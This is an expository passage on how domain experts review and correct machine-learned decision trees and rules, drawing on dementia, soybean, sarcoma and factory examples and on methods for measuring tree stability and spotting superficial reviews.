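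The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, while the second had no connection with it. Their average ratings differed by about three points, which is more than the constraints raised either neurologist's average, so the ratings depended more on the reviewer than on the constraints.

A rating of 2.38 out of 10 is also low. Rules like the third line of one constrained list may be part of the reason. That line classifies any remaining patient with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever mistakes the patient makes. Education acts in the expected direction there, but few neurologists would screen a highly educated patient that way.

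The same researchers repeated the comparison in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), adding a second data set about the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. Both studies used rules instead of trees, and neither observed whether the doctors went on to use the rules.

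### A familiar factor is missing

Sometimes the specialist objects that the tree leaves out a factor. The first step is to check whether the factor was in the data, since a program can't test something nobody recorded. If it was there, the next step is to divide the cases at the relevant leaf by that factor.

Suppose 20 of the 200 patients at a "low risk" leaf became ill, and a doctor complains that the tree ignores smoking. If 16 of the 80 smokers and 4 of the 120 nonsmokers became ill, the rates are 20% and 3%, and the doctor has found a real gap in the tree. If instead 8 smokers and 12 nonsmokers became ill, both rates are 10%, and the tests higher up have already accounted for anything smoking would add. The comparison is worth repeating on new cases, because if enough factors are tried, one of them will separate sick patients from healthy ones at any leaf by chance.

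Michie expected the second result to be common. In his experience, experts easily name the measurements that matter but often include some that later prove redundant. The program leaves these out, and the expert may object. Michie suspected that redundant factors might still help experts think, much as superstitions can help athletes.

A tree can also omit a factor without losing accuracy, because other tests stand in for it. Shapiro's chess program classified checkmates correctly without testing for checkmate, but gave the wrong reason. In such cases the expert is right to want the factor added, at least if people will rely on the explanations.

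The data may also include too few cases to show that a factor matters. Zelic, Kononenko and colleagues used learned trees, among other methods, to help diagnose sports injuries. They didn't have enough data to diagnose every injury reliably, so they added rules written by experts.

### A tree that changes with the data

In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney describes a factory where engineers used decision trees to find out why a manufacturing process sometimes had a low yield. The engineers had good reason to believe that the causes stayed much the same over time. When new batches of data produced radically different trees, they lost confidence in the trees, even after seeing that they were accurate.

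Correlated attributes are one cause of this instability. In the thyroid data, for example, one batch of patients may slightly favor a test of TT4 and the next a test of the closely related FTI. The resulting trees look different but agree on most real patients, so comparing their answers on real patients would miss the problem. Turney therefore compares them on invented cases:

1. Divide the training cases at random into two halves and grow a tree from each.
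2. Invent many cases, say 10,000, with every combination of attribute values equally likely.
3. Record how often the two trees give the same answer.
4. Repeat with new random halves and average the results.

Turney explains the invented cases with a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped. The definition fitted everything the philosopher had met, until a pupil brought in a plucked chicken. Like the chicken, random cases separate attributes that normally occur together. But they also include patients who could never exist, so a low score may reflect disagreements that don't matter in practice.

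Turney's measure deliberately ignores how a tree looks, so that two trees with identical answers count as the same. But a specialist who has learned one tree has to learn the new layout too. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, compare the structure directly. They match each path in one tree with the most similar path in the other, choosing the matches that make the total difference as small as possible:

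distance = sum of differences between matched paths + sum of weights of unmatched paths

For a numerical attribute, the difference between two paths is the change in its upper and lower limits, divided by twice its range. Two paths that end in different classes get an extra penalty. Suppose one tree assigns "high risk" to everyone over 60 and another to everyone over 70, and ages range from 0 to 100. Each tree has two paths, and each pair of matched paths differs by 10/200 = 0.05, so the distance between the trees is 0.10. If the penalty for different classes is 2, the largest possible distance between trees with one test is 8, so the distance here is 1.25% of the maximum.

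Bertsimas and Digalakis tried this on 930 patients with sarcoma, a rare type of cancer. They grew one tree from half the training data in the usual way, then another from all of it. The first tree was four tests deep and used five attributes, while the second was two tests deep and used two attributes. The distance between them was 11.21% of the maximum.

Their own method grows many trees from random samples of the first half of the data, and many more from samples of the full data. From the second group, it picks a tree that predicts well and resembles the trees in the first group. With this method, the sarcoma tree kept the same attributes when the data doubled. Only one cutoff moved, by about 7% of the attribute's range, and the distance was 0.18%.

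Across six medical problems, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one made the trees 38% more stable. The average AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random one without it) fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The stable trees were also smaller, with about 44 nodes instead of 56. Bertsimas and Digalakis expect physicians to trust such trees more after retraining, which seems likely, but they didn't ask any physicians.

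A simpler check is to grow the tree many times from different samples and count how often each test appears at the root. In the same study, every tree for spleen injuries began with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. For breast cancer, the most common root test appeared in only 39% of the trees. A doctor could reasonably ask what the spleen result means, but shouldn't read much into the root test of a single breast cancer tree.

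A tree may also change because the process itself has changed, which is easier to notice if the method normally gives similar trees. Turney considered this the main reason to want a stable method, since engineers could use its trees to monitor a factory.

### The soybean rules

An expert can come to prefer a program's rules to his own, as the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen did in the soybean trial. The task was to distinguish 19 common diseases using 35 attributes, each with two to seven possible values. Michie's account of the trial concerns rules rather than trees.

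Jacobsen was already known for his own classification of soybean diseases. On the 376 new plants, his first rules made about 64 mistakes and his improved ones about 26, while the program's rules made one. Michie wrote that Jacobsen was still using the program's rules in the mid-1980s, about a decade later.

Jacobsen presumably found his own rules plausible, since they came from him. He changed his mind because of a comparison on new plants and a serious but failed attempt to catch up. This evidence is a better basis for acceptance than a first impression, but it led to only one expert's decision, and Michie doesn't say whether Jacobsen objected to any individual rule. Michie concluded that readable rules are useful in themselves, even if nobody runs them on a computer.

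### Correcting the tree

It makes sense to begin with the corrections that interfere least with what the program learned.

Renaming an attribute doesn't change the tree's answers. If "address errors above 2" confuses a doctor, "forgets most of the address" may help if it describes what the test measures, but an exaggerated name will mislead everyone who reads the tree later. Replacing an attribute takes more work because the program has to grow the tree again, and the new tree may be less accurate. If nobody recorded the attribute the expert wants, someone also has to find its value for every training case.

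The next option is to require tests to act in the known direction. An expert has to state the direction for each attribute, and some attributes don't have one. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a constraint in either direction would be wrong. The constraints also prevented FOCL from adding a test in the wrong direction, however strong the evidence for it. Pazzani and colleagues planned a softer version that would allow such a test if no sufficiently informative alternative satisfied the constraints.

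If the tree fails on one kind of case, the expert can supply counterexamples and have the program learn again. Michie reports that specialists did this more often than they edited rules directly. This method worked well in chess, where every example had a definite class and the tree had to fit all of them. With noisy data, pruning may remove a branch that covers only one new example, so the expert may need to find a dozen real cases. Adding those cases will make a rare condition look more common than it is. Relearning may also change branches that the expert had already approved, which then need another review.

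Editing the tree by hand is the most direct way to correct it, but also the easiest to get wrong. A hand-written branch may not be supported by any cases in the data, and the next retraining will erase it unless someone has kept a record. Moving a cutoff near the root also sends some cases into branches that the program built from different cases.

A reviewer can correct one decision without changing the tree. *SemTree* (2026) describes a program that checks online shop listings against advertising rules. In one of its trees, the first question is whether a listing explicitly describes growing taller. If it does, the second is whether the description concerns minors, who are exempt from that rule. For one listing, the program answered yes to the second question with a probability of only 0.51. A reviewer changed the answer to no, attached the relevant passage and reran the unchanged tree,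 which then reported a violation. If reviewers keep overriding the answer to the same question, however, the question probably needs rewording.

After any correction except a new name, someone has to measure accuracy again on cases that neither the program nor the expert has used. A small test set can't reliably detect a small loss of accuracy. With 105 patients and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is nearly three percentage points, which is why Pazzani's group averaged 50 trials. Looking at the cases whose answers changed is more informative. If an edit changes the answers for 12 of 1,000 patients, and the old tree was right about nine of them and the new tree about three, the edit has added six errors. The expert can look at all 12 patients before deciding whether to keep the edit.

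### Plausibility and truth

All of this assumes that the expert's knowledge is correct, and a plausible tree can be wrong. People often judge a detailed description to be more likely than a shorter one that includes it, although adding a condition can never increase the number of cases that fit. A doctor may therefore find a rule listing five signs of dementia more convincing than a rule listing two, because it gives a fuller picture of a patient. Gaines notes that people may also prefer a larger structure made of familiar concepts to a smaller one made of unfamiliar ones.

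Gaines also argues that expert judgment is a poor starting point for discovery, because the most interesting discoveries are surprising. The first reaction to them may well be negative, and acceptance takes time. An expert who removes every surprising test will be left with a tree that contains only what they already believed.

In the diabetes tree from Bastani's group, a constraint that an extra diagnosis can never lower the risk would have removed the branch that revealed the link between earlier doctor's visits and lower risk, even though the constraint would have seemed reasonable.

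Accuracy figures may not reveal that experts have imposed a false belief. Pazzani and colleagues also ran FOCL with every constraint reversed, so that greater age and more mistakes could count only as signs of being normal. Accuracy fell significantly, from 90.7% to 88.1%, so the correct constraints did contain useful information. But C4.5's ordinary trees were only 86.7% accurate on the same problem, so the 88.1% figure alone would have given no reason to suspect that every constraint was wrong.

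Supporters of plausibility checks can reply that most odd tests come from small samples, mistaken labels or missing attributes rather than real discoveries, and that the expert's objection often reveals the fault. The dementia results support this, since removing the wrong-way tests did not reduce accuracy. Other tests could supply whatever information those tests had contributed. The rule that treats being over 86 as a sign of normal memory is also suspicious, because there may have been few patients of that age, or the registry may have recruited unusually healthy ones.

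It is best to investigate an odd test before deleting it. Analysts can train the model with and without the constraint and compare the two on new cases. If they do equally well, the analysts can use the one the expert prefers. If the constraint clearly lowers accuracy, the odd test carries real information about the data, and someone should read the records of the patients it affects. The explanation may be a coding error, a missing attribute or a fact about the disease. Telling a discovery from a peculiarity of the original records will probably require data from another hospital or a new study.

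### Signs that a review has failed

The clearest sign of a superficial review is that the expert approves the tree without applying it to a single case. Such approval is only a first impression, and could just as easily reflect politeness or lack of time. Asking the expert to classify a few patients by hand using the tree, including some whose answers are surprising, usually shows whether the approval is well founded. So does planting an error, as in the protocol for testing comprehension. If the expert approves a tree with two of its classes swapped, their approval of the real tree means little.

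A review form can hide disagreement. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four clinicians reviewed AI-written criteria for scoring medical answers, a task similar to reviewing a tree. Together they annotated 230 cases and wrote 387 free-text explanations. Those reviewing spine cases rewrote criteria they considered wrong for the patient, while those reviewing obesity cases mostly left the wording alone and used a yes-or-no box marked "verified". The paper attributes this to conservatism in the specialty, but a ticked box looks the same whether the reviewer read carefully and agreed or had stopped reading. Nobody changed the number of points for a criterion, because the form didn't allow it. A form for reviewing trees should let the expert change any test, cutoff or leaf, and ask for a reason even when the expert changes nothing.

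It is also a bad sign if the only reviewer helped build the tree, given how far apart the two neurologists' ratings were. Another bad sign is if reviewers remove every surprising test without listing what they removed, because nobody can then check the deleted tests when new data arrive, and any real discovery among them is lost.
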